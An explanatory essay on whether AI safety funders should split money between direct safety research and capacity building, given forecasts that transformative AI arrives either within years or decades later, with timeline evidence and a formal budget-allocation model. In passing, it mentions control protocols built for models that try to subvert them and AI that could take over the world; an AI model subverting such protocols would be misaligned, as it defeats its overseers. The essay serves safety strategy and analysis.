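# Two-peaked AI timelines and the split between direct safety work and capacity building

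## Two kinds of safety work and two dates for transformative AI

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some people in the field expect AI to transform the world within a few years, while others expect this only after decades. Someone who takes both possibilities seriously, but thinks the years in between are less likely, may struggle to decide what to work on, because work that would help a great deal in one case may be nearly useless in the other.

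A funder with $10 million might think transformative AI is equally likely to arrive within five years or in about thirty, after researchers have found some new method. One team applies for money to study today's models, look for dangerous behaviour in them and build safeguards. Another applies for money to train new safety researchers through courses, fellowships and doctoral stipends. If transformative AI arrives within five years, the first team's results will be relevant to those systems or to similar ones, but many of the doctoral students will still be writing their theses. If it arrives in thirty, much of the first team's work will concern models no longer in use, while the former students will have laboratories and students of their own.

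Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, faces this choice and pays for both kinds of work. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists grants to Redwood Research, which develops safety protocols meant to work even when a model tries to subvert them, and to MATS, a programme that connects early-career researchers with expert mentors. Asya Bergal, a member of the funder's capacity-building team, wrote *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), which puts the team's 2025 giving at over $150 million. The team has about a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking staff.

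### Terms

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of scientific progress. Writers define the threshold differently. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* sets it at a change at least as large as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord means AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. Two people can therefore give different dates while expecting much the same course of events.

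Since nobody can name the year with confidence, a careful forecast takes the form of a timeline distribution: a person's probabilities for the date at which transformative AI arrives. A mixture is a distribution that someone forms by weighting two or more scenarios, each with its own distribution of dates. The funder's mixture has two. In the soon scenario, transformative AI arrives within a few years by scaling and extending current methods. In the late scenario current methods fall short, and transformative AI arrives decades later, after a new paradigm. If *p* is the weight on the soon scenario, the probability density at any date *t* is

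$f(t) = p\,f_{\text{soon}}(t) + (1-p)\,f_{\text{late}}(t)$

and for the funder *p* is 0.5. When the two scenarios lie far apart compared with the spread of dates inside each, the curve has two peaks and a valley between them. The average date is then a poor thing to plan for. The funder's average falls around year seventeen, in the valley, and a programme timed to mature in that year would come a dozen years too late for the soon scenario and would have had thirteen years to go stale by the late one.

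Direct work lowers the risk itself. Technical safety research on current systems is direct work, and so is pressing for a policy that takes effect soon. Capacity building enlarges the effort that people can make later: it covers training researchers and founding organisations or whole fields, and also saving money and earning trust. (Usage varies. Open Philanthropy, before its change of name, used the term more narrowly, for bringing new talent into the field, supporting the people already there and contributing to public discussion.)

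The two kinds of work overlap. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes in its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) that an academic can spend most of the week on research and still train dozens of students, and that SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill, set off a wide public debate. The label depends on whether the work is expected to lower risk mainly through its own results or through the later work it makes possible.

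A split funds both kinds of work from one budget. A corner puts the whole budget into one kind. The term comes from optimisation, where the best choice sometimes lies at the end of the permitted range. If the two scenarios are equally likely, it does not follow that the budget should be split evenly, or split at all.

### When an hour of work is worth most

The choice between direct work and capacity building is largely a question of timing. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked how the value of a unit of work depends on when someone does it. (Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.) He described five effects, one of which favours waiting. The other four favour starting early, though they don't all favour the same kind of work.

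The effect that favours waiting is nearsightedness. People see distant dangers poorly, so they misdirect some of their early work on them. Ord imagines a researcher who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. It may turn out that another risk mattered more, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation was the better route. Her choice would still have been reasonable, but she could have achieved more by waiting until she knew more. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016), a profile of one of Ord's Oxford colleagues, gives an example closer to the late scenario, in which researchers spend years making deep neural networks safe and transparent, and general AI then arrives on an entirely different architecture. Nearsightedness reduces the value of direct work most. It affects money and political influence much less, because people can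 still use them for whatever proves important at the end.

Course setting means checking whether the whole effort is going in the right direction and changing it if it isn't. Ord's example is the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. They might be building up specialists on one risk when they should be bringing in people with more general skills. Each year of delay adds to the misplaced investment, so the correction is worth more the sooner it comes.

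Self-improvement is also worth more when done early, for a similar reason. A degree taken at twenty is useful for a whole career, about three times as long as one taken at fifty. An organisation likewise gains more if it becomes more efficient, or less likely to collapse, early on. Ord says this applies only to improvements that last and need little upkeep.

Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord's simplest example is investing money. At a few percent a year after inflation, the earnings from an hour's work will buy about twice as much labour in two or three decades. Movement building can go faster because recruits bring in more recruits. Ord thought a movement could grow at double-digit annual rates for a time, and he found it quite conceivable that one early hour of work could produce a hundred later hours. He expected growth to level off once the movement had reached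 the people who are easiest to interest. He also warned that a movement that grows too quickly may change its core values or fall apart.

Bergal argues for growth by comparing two uses of a small amount of time. Someone can spend it on direct work, or on persuading an equally talented friend to do such work for life. Persuading the friend nearly doubles that person's lifetime contribution, provided that such friends exist and that persuasion works. There is some evidence that it does. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety with a staff of seven, has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time jobs in the field. If the courses account for a tenth of those careers, seven people have added nearly a hundred since 2021. But the tenth is an assumption, and many of those thousand may have signed up because they already meant to enter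 the field. In 2023, Bergal's team also surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and 60% named a programme the team had funded as one of the four main influences on their careers. She warns that the sample came partly from capacity-building organisations themselves, and that respondents knew which funder was asking.

Serial depth concerns tasks whose stages people must finish in order. Builders cannot add the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If protection against some risk needs a long chain of discoveries, extra staff in the final year will not make up for a late start. In *What timelines to act on* (2026), Delaney suggests certain international agreements as a present-day example. Serial depth is a reason to start direct work early, whereas course setting, self-improvement and growth are reasons to do other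 things first. Ord was less sure of it than of the other effects, because the examples he knew from business had a timescale of a couple of years at most.

### Advice that needs decades

Ord concluded from these effects that people should put more into "meta-level" work over the next decade, meaning course setting, self-improvement and growth. In the decades beyond, they should turn more to "object-level" research on specific risks. Object-level work is direct work, and meta-level work is roughly capacity building plus course setting. He expected good career advice to shift accordingly, from movement building or course setting to gathering flexible resources, and then to specialist technical research.

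He did allow for some early research, which can show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect for the subject and give a movement something to gather around. But he valued that research much more for helping with course setting, self-improvement and growth than for reducing the risk directly.

He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or on better direction could produce ten times as much value. Neither number comes from data. If both are measured against a unit of later research, a unit of growth now is worth a hundred units of research now, but only if there is time to do the research later.

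Ord cited a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group he belonged to. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among those classed as top AI researchers it was 2050. He concluded that most of the risk was roughly 25 to 35 years away.

Growth has less time to compound if transformative AI is five years away instead of thirty. Money that grows at 3% a year is 16% larger after five years and 2.4 times as large after thirty. A movement that grows by 10% a year reaches 1.6 times its size after five years and would reach about 17 times after thirty if it never levelled off. To turn one hour into a hundred within five years, a movement would have to grow to two and a half times its size every year. A recruit who needs two years of training has three years left to work before the early date and twenty-eight before the late one. Nearsightedness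 also matters less, since researchers who look five years ahead can study systems much like the ones that will matter. If everyone puts off direct work until the field is larger, it may never happen.

Some capacity building is quick enough to partly avoid this delay. According to one reply in the discussion under *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, people often start doing useful work less than a year after first getting involved, even some university students. Other forms are inherently slow. Ord's 2026 list of projects that pay off only after some years includes founding a research field and completing a PhD, and he estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to having a real effect.

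In a postscript to the 2014 essay, Ord added an argument for early direct work that he credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt, the subject of Kumar's profile. Its premises are that nobody knows when the risk will arrive, that each extra unit of labour on it achieves less than the one before, and that the amount of labour per year will rise. If the risk arrives early, few people will have worked on it, so an extra unit of work will make a larger difference. Some direct work now is a hedge against that outcome, and Ord accepted that the effect could be large. A reader had made much the same point the day after Ord's essay appeared on a discussion forum, using dates similar to the funder's, with AI arriving in either ten or fifty years.

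Cotton-Barratt (2015) wrote in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that a later arrival of AI favours meta-level work, such as encouraging people into safety careers, which could take decades to produce results. An early arrival, he wrote, favours object-level work, perhaps with narrow assumptions about what the AI will look like, so that researchers have at least some cases solved. Kumar draws a similar contrast: if AI is exactly five years away, that favours the most essential safety work, such as making AI systems more transparent, and if it is thirty years away, that favours more theoretical research.

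Each half of this advice is sensible for its own date. But the funder considers both dates plausible and has one budget, so every doctoral stipend reduces the money for research on current models. Cotton-Barratt thought this conflict might call for a portfolio of separate efforts aimed at the two scenarios, rather than one strategy meant to serve both. Whether a given budget should fund both kinds of work or only one depends on how much each further dollar achieves in each scenario.

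## Why AI might come either soon or decades later

There are two arguments for expecting transformative AI either within five years or in about thirty, with the years in between less likely. First, AI companies are adding computing power and researchers at a rate they cannot keep up much beyond 2030. Second, current methods may lack something essential, and nobody knows how long it would take to find it.

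### Growth that cannot last

Benjamin Todd makes the first argument at length in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people.

AI has improved mainly because companies have used more computing power ("compute") and more researchers have found better algorithms. The compute used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year. Better chips explain some of that growth, but higher spending explains more, rising about 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms also make each unit of compute go about three times as far each year, so "effective" compute has grown about twelvefold a year.

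Companies are spending tens of billions of dollars on clusters that by 2028 could train a model with 100 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions. They might be able to afford it, since revenue from frontier AI is around $100 billion a year and would reach $10 trillion by about 2030 on its current trend. Chips are harder to get. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and these already take up around half of its most advanced capacity. After one more doubling, growth would depend on how fast TSMC can build new factories. Those factories need lithography machines that only one company, ASML, makes, and ASML may be able to support just 20% more chips a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, total compute will grow by about 50% a year, whereas it now triples each year.

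The supply of researchers has limits too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so even steady progress needs a workforce that keeps multiplying. 80,000 Hours expects the workforce's growth to slow in the early 2030s. If growth in both compute and the workforce slows dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

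AI could escape this slowdown by earning enough to pay for its own next round of training, or by doing the work of the missing researchers. If it does neither by about 2028–2032, the hazard rate falls. (The hazard rate is the chance that transformative AI arrives in the coming year, given that it has not yet arrived.)

In a simple model, transformative AI needs some unknown multiple of today's compute, and each further tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that suffices. The probability of arrival in a given year is then proportional to the logarithm of that year's growth factor. If compute growth slows from tripling each year to 50% a year, the logarithm falls from ln 3 ≈ 1.10 to ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, so the yearly probability drops by a little under two-thirds. A hundredfold increase takes about four years at the faster rate and eleven at the slower one.

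The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made the same argument more briefly in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He wrote that it is "either this decade or bust", then added that he really meant a lower probability per year. The correction matters because a yearly probability that falls by two-thirds still leaves a substantial chance of AGI in the 2030s. More spending may also ease the limits. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the going rate for it, and the $150 billion TSMC invested over the past five years is small compared with the trillions that AI might be earning.

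So limits on growth explain why AI might be especially likely to arrive in the next few years, and why the probability would decline after that. They give no reason to think that AI is more likely to arrive in 2055 than in 2040.

### If current methods lack something

Patel thought the missing ability was continual learning, which means improving at a job by doing it. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to use language models for podcast tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The models were passable from the start but never got better. A human editor notices small things over months and adjusts, while a model loses what it has learned when the session ends. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes. He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to existing models.

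80,000 Hours gives a related argument as the best case against its own view. Recent progress owes much to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, as in mathematics and coding. But much professional work is vague, takes months and depends on knowing the people involved. A programmer who spends half the week writing code and becomes ten times faster at it gets less than twice as much done overall.

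Even very fast progress in engineering might not lead to general superintelligence. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, expects models to be superhuman at engineering large computing clusters within a few years. But he argues in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that this will make experiments easier without making the models dramatically different in nature.

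In the late scenario, current AI systems lack something essential that more compute won't provide, and their impressive results are weak evidence about when somebody will find it.

One reason for doubt is that people have been wrong about such gaps before. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Within months, a model answered the question with some consistency. Another reason is that AI companies look for new methods before their current ones run out. When gains from larger models seemed to be slowing in 2024, researchers turned to reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and progress sped up. Patel found this episode less encouraging, because the idea looks simple in hindsight but took two years after GPT-4 to work. He still gave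 even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

AI therefore arrives late only if current methods fall short and finding better ones takes decades. The chance of the search taking that long depends on how many discoveries are missing. 80,000 Hours estimates that a new driver of progress turns up every year or two, and something as fundamental as deep learning or the transformer (the design behind current language models) about once every ten years. The table assumes that fundamental discoveries arrive at random at that average rate and that AI needs one, two or three more of them. It gives the probability that at least one is still missing after twenty years, with a second column for discoveries arriving twice as fast.

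| Discoveries needed | One per decade on average | One every five years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 2% |
| 2 | 41% | 9% |
| 3 | 68% | 24% |

Someone who thinks AI needs only one more idea should not expect to wait decades. A long wait becomes likely if several ideas are missing and the search for them doesn't speed up. Nobody knows how many ideas are missing, but by late 2026 there was some evidence about how fast the search was going.

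### AI that speeds up AI research

Much of that evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. The team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, compute and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

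The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. It could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the team found most informative. Standard tests are less useful than they were because models have outgrown them. METR measures how long tasks take human experts and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. By September 2026 the best models had passed sixteen hours, which is beyond the original scale. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

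METR's findings changed many forecasts, including Patel's. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November he expected AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months. Progress in mathematics also changed his forecast. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours.

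AI still does best in mathematics when someone else has posed the problem. Patel quotes Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry. If the late scenario is right, AI research may need exactly that ability. Patel replies that AI companies care whether a new training recipe works and have little use for theory, so a machine that keeps trying combinations of known ideas suits them well. His example is the transformer, published in 2017. Many researchers had already seen the value of attention, its central mechanism, and an AI researcher he knows thinks they could have built it two years earlier.

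In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still held that models lack basic abilities for continual learning and are less productive as a result. But he had changed his estimate of how soon AI research itself might fix this.

Karthik Tadepalli's views moved in the opposite direction. He first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then explained in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) why he had become less comfortable with his own conclusions.

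First, he thinks compute could still explain much of the acceleration, despite METR's result. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. In one model he cites, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. He thinks such an increase is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more compute for experiments. This matters for the late scenario because acceleration caused by AI can feed itself, whereas acceleration caused by compute depends on an input whose growth will probably slow around 2030.

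Tadepalli also distrusts the speed-ups that employees report. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, staff said that AI made their own work up to twelve times faster. Tadepalli calculates that if the true speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, and he doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of an earlier model, GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of their team's compute. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3 times in individual work and 1.10 to 1.12 times in overall progress. Those figures exclude whatever GPT-5.2 was already contributing, and he expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

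His other main point is that METR studied only AI research. An AI better than any human at improving AI might still lack the data or experience to run a hospital or negotiate a treaty. People who expect a long wait usually think the hard step is going from AI research to other kinds of work, and METR did not study that step.

On balance, the evidence makes a very slow search for new methods less likely, because AI is clearly doing some of the searching. But it doesn't show that the search will succeed soon. A doubled pace on tasks with clear answers may help much less with a problem that nobody has yet been able to state.

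### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), member Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

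Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's report to imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They then forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" in several ways. Extending the recent trend in models' research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending the growth in self-reported speed-ups gave mid-2028. Among the runs of their main model that matched a speed-up of 1.7, the median was February 2027. Several of these results depend on METR's estimate or on the self-reports that Tadepalli distrusts, so they are not fully independent confirmation. If the estimate or the self-reports are too high, the forecasts that use them are too early.

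Other forecasters used different thresholds. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the change was in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting. Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who has long expected slower progress.

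| Forecaster | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over a team of the best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher, as above | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under |
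| Hassabis, in Kanchwala | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
| Patel | At least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| 80,000 Hours | AI with transformative effects | 40% in the next few years, 30% after that but before 2036, 30% other outcomes, including a wait of decades |
| Ord, in Forethought | Could take over the world if its goals went wrong, and is doubling the pace of science and technology | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
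| Erdil, in Patel | An intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Some of these disagreements are smaller than they look. A superhuman AI researcher could exist for years before AI automated most other work, so someone could accept both the first row and Erdil's median. AI can also become able to do jobs before it is widely used to do them. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, discusses a forecast that gives a 25% chance by 2027 of AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In that forecast's central scenario, as the commenter describes it, AI is doing half of such jobs less than ten years after becoming able to do them.

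The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much AI will speed up its own development. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that, within the next three years, AI will improve itself through better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips and data, fast enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo puts this above 50%. He expects weaknesses such as models' need for large amounts of data to "melt away" once AI research is automated. If he's right, missing ideas won't cause a long delay, because AI will find them.

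Erdil's 2040, the most cautious date in the table that doesn't depend on feedback of this kind, is only fourteen years away. When Ord compared forecasts earlier in 2026, Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. In his essay for Forethought, Ord repeats Helen Toner's observation that "long" timelines once meant more than thirty years and now often mean ten or twenty. A funder who puts half of all probability around 2056 expects a longer wait than Erdil does.

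Ord's own distribution does leave room for such a wait. He argues that nearly everyone should have a broad distribution, partly because well-informed people still disagree after years of argument. Anyone with a narrow range must assume that the others are mistaken, but in a disagreement between equals, each person is wrong half the time. His other reason is that individual experts are unsure themselves. Every leading estimate that the research group Epoch AI collected in 2023 had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide.

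METR's report came out after Ord's essay, and the disagreement has narrowed since, but the essay's main argument holds up fairly well. In November, with much the same public evidence, Erdil still gave about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50% for the same event. A person who can't tell which of them is right should choose a probability between the two and leave a good deal of probability for dates after 2040. The rapid changes of mind also support the essay's argument. Patel's estimate went from most of a decade to a couple of years within a few months, and someone whose estimate can shrink that much should allow for it growing again.

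### Two peaks, or one with a long tail

None of these forecasts has an obvious second peak. How far apart two scenarios must lie to produce one is easiest to see in an equal mixture of two normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same standard deviation σ, whose means lie a distance 2*d* apart. By symmetry, the combined curve is level at the midpoint. It has a valley there if it curves upwards, and the second derivative at the midpoint is

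$f''(m) = \dfrac{1}{\sigma^{3}}\left(\dfrac{d^{2}}{\sigma^{2}} - 1\right)\varphi\!\left(\dfrac{d}{\sigma}\right)$

where φ is the standard normal density, which is always positive. The expression is therefore positive only if *d* is greater than σ. So the curve has two peaks only if the means differ by more than two standard deviations.

With means of five and thirty years, the curve has two peaks only if the standard deviation is under 12.5 years. With a standard deviation of five, the curve at the midpoint is less than a tenth as high as at the peaks. With a standard deviation of ten, the dip is only about 13%, and with fifteen there is no dip. Normal curves fit dates only roughly, since they put some probability in the past, and the late scenario is surely more spread out than the soon one. But with more realistic curves, uncertainty within the scenarios can still fill in the dip between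 them.

The number of missing discoveries also affects whether a forecast has two peaks. If AI requires just one and discoveries arrive at random, the most likely year for it is always the next one, so the late scenario adds a tail but no second peak. If AI requires three, at an average of one per decade, the most likely date is twenty years away and the average is thirty. Combining this with a soon scenario that ends within a few years produces two peaks. A two-peaked forecast therefore requires something that makes arrival in the 2030s unlikely even though people are searching, such as a series of discoveries that each take years.

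Most published forecasts have one peak and a long right-hand tail. Ord reports Kokotajlo's forecast, from before the November update, for when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, the median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. The yearly probability in the 80,000 Hours forecast also falls steadily. It gives a 40% chance to "the next few years", which is about 13% a year if that means 2027 to 2029. The 30% for 2030 to 2035 is 5% a year, and the last 30%, spread over the following three decades, is 1% a year.

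Someone with a curve like this can still face the funder's problem. Let *v*(*x*, *t*) be the value of a plan *x* if transformative AI arrives at date *t*. The plan's expected value is

$V(x) = \int f(t)\,v(x,t)\,dt$

If the value depends only on whether AI arrives before or after some cutoff, this reduces to

$V(x) = p\,v_{\text{soon}}(x) + (1-p)\,v_{\text{late}}(x)$

where *p* is the total probability before the cutoff. The shape of the curve has dropped out. Ord's distribution has one peak, but with a cutoff at his median of 2038 it gives *p* = 0.5, just like the funder's. Two people with that weight and the same two values for each plan should choose the same plan, even if only one of them sees a valley when they draw their curves.

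The cutoff hides differences among dates on the same side of it. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 and finishes in 2032 would be too late if AI arrives in 2029, but would have three years to work if it arrives in 2035. A 2038 cutoff counts both dates as "soon". For a funder who puts a 30% chance on AI arriving in the early 2030s, as 80,000 Hours does, that student may be a good investment even if the late scenario never happens.

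## When a fixed budget should be split

In the simplest version of the funder's problem, the funder commits the whole $10 million today and can't change the plan later. Most real funders can spread their spending over years, but the one-off choice is enough to show why someone who thinks both scenarios are plausible might still be right to pay for only one kind of work.

Suppose a funder with a budget of one unit puts a share *x* into direct work, which helps only in the soon scenario, and the remaining 1 − *x* into capacity building, which helps only in the late one. If each unit of capacity building yields *G* units of later effort, where *G* is the growth multiple, the funder will have *G*(1 − *x*) units of effort in the late scenario. For example, if *G* is 4 and the funder spends $6 million of a $10 million budget on direct work, the other $4 million will eventually yield as much effort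 as $16 million would buy.

The returns curve *f* gives the chance of success for any amount of effort. The funder wants the *x* that maximises

$V(x) = p\,f(x) + (1-p)\,f\big(G(1-x)\big)$

The formula ignores that some direct work would keep its value after a change of methods. Using the same curve for both problems assumes that they are equally hard and equally important. The formula also treats the funder as the only one spending money on AI safety, which makes a large difference.

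An extra unit of money adds *p f′*(*x*) if spent on direct work and (1 − *p*)*G f′*(*G*(1 − *x*)) if spent on capacity building. The funder should move money towards whichever adds more until the two are equal or there is nothing left to move. *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation* (Rao, 2026) proves the general rule for dividing practice time between skills. If practice brings diminishing returns and every skill adds to the total, the best schedule makes the last hour on each practised skill equally valuable and leaves out any skill whose first hour would be worth less. So even with diminishing returns, the best plan may be to spend the whole budget on one kind of work.

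### Constant returns

Suppose each extra unit of effort adds the same amount *k* to the chance of success. Then

$V(x) = k\,\big[\,p\,x + (1-p)\,G\,(1-x)\,\big]$

and moving a dollar has the same effect however many dollars the funder has already moved. The whole budget should go to direct work if *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, and to capacity building if *p* is less. If the two are equal, every division is as good as every other.

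Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *G* is 4. A unit of direct work is then worth 0.5*k* and a unit of capacity building 2*k*, so capacity building should get the whole budget. An even split would give up more than a third of the value. Direct work would be the better choice only if *p* were above 0.8, or above 0.99 with the hundredfold multiple that Ord found conceivable. With *G* at 4, a rise in *p* from 0.79 to 0.81 abruptly switches the best plan from spending everything on capacity building to spending everything on direct work.

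Some problems have roughly constant returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a pile of trash in a backyard, where paying for twice as much hauling removes about twice as much trash. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gave a similar estimate for AI risk, suggesting that each year of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) lowers existential risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, removing an initial risk of 50% would take 50 years. But the paper also says that researchers may solve the easy problems first, in which case the risk would fall quickly and then more slowly.

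Diminishing returns are more plausible for research. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* compares research to drawing ideas from an urn, any of which might be the one researchers need. Researchers try the most promising ideas first, so each later draw is less likely to help.

### Logarithmic returns

With logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. Going from $1 million to $2 million helps as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. Up to a constant factor, the funder's problem becomes

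$V(x) = p\log x + (1-p)\log(1-x) + (1-p)\log G$

*G* now appears only in the last term, which is the same for every *x*. Setting the derivative *p*/*x* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*) to zero gives *x* = *p*. A funder who thinks the soon scenario has a 50% chance should put half the money into direct work, whether capacity building multiplies effort by four or by a hundred.

Even a large difference in *G* does not change the best split. A higher *G* multiplies the effort available in the late scenario by the same factor under every plan, and with logarithmic returns, multiplying effort by a given factor always adds the same amount of value. The funder therefore gains equally from a higher *G* under every plan.

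Gamblers know this rule as proportional betting, or Kelly betting. *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) studies a gambler who divides all her money among the horses in a race. Only the bet on the winning horse pays, and it pays the stake times the odds. The funder's problem has the same form, with one horse for the soon scenario at odds of 1 and another for the late scenario at odds of *G*. Kelly considered a gambler who reinvests her winnings over many such races. Her wealth grows fastest if the share she bets on each horse equals its probability of winning, whatever the odds.

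Kelly's argument depends on repeated bets, because wealth multiplies from one race to the next, but the funder bets only once. The funder should therefore split the budget as the gambler would only if the chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort.

The gambling mathematics also gives the cost of a wrong split. With logarithmic returns, a funder who chooses *x* when the best share is *p* does as well as someone who splits correctly but has only this fraction of the budget:

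$\left(\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^{p}\left(\dfrac{1-x}{1-p}\right)^{1-p}$

If *p* = 0.5, putting 40% into direct work instead of 50% is as bad as losing 2% of the budget. Putting in 20% is as bad as losing a fifth of it, and 10% as bad as losing two-fifths. Small errors therefore do little harm, which is fortunate because hardly anyone knows *p* to within ten percentage points. Putting in nothing is as bad as losing the whole budget. That can't be literally right, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, whereas a real chance of success never falls below zero. The problem disappears once other people's work is included.

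### Why growth can favour either kind of work

Returns might diminish more slowly or more quickly than logarithmically. A convenient family of curves has constant curvature γ: after *r* units of effort, the value of the next unit is proportional to *r* to the power −γ. Constant returns have γ = 0 and logarithmic returns have γ = 1. If γ is 0.5, the chance of success rises with the square root of effort, so quadrupling effort doubles it. If γ is 2, the chance of failure is inversely proportional to effort, so doubling effort halves it.

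Making the last dollar equally valuable in both uses gives

$\dfrac{x}{1-x} = \left[\dfrac{p}{(1-p)\,G^{\,1-\gamma}}\right]^{1/\gamma}$

Bleuler and colleagues derive the equivalent formula for horse races, using a parameter β equal to 1 − γ. The formula splits the budget for any γ above zero, but the proportions vary a great deal. The table gives the share of the budget that should go to direct work for an illustrative *p* = 0.5.

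| Growth multiple *G* | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 59% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 67% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% | 91% |

Faster growth (a higher *G*) reduces the share for direct work in the first column and raises it in the last, because it has two opposing effects. Each dollar of capacity building yields more units of later effort, but the late scenario then has more effort altogether, so each unit achieves less.

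Suppose *G* is 4 and the funder starts from an even split. A dollar of capacity building yields four times as many units as a dollar of direct work. If γ is 0.5, each of those units is worth half as much as one in the soon scenario, so a dollar of capacity building is worth twice as much as a dollar of direct work, and the funder should move money into capacity building. If γ is 2, each unit is worth a sixteenth as much, so a dollar of capacity building is worth a quarter as much as a dollar of direct work, and the funder should move money into direct work. With logarithmic returns, the larger number of units and the lower value of each cancel exactly.

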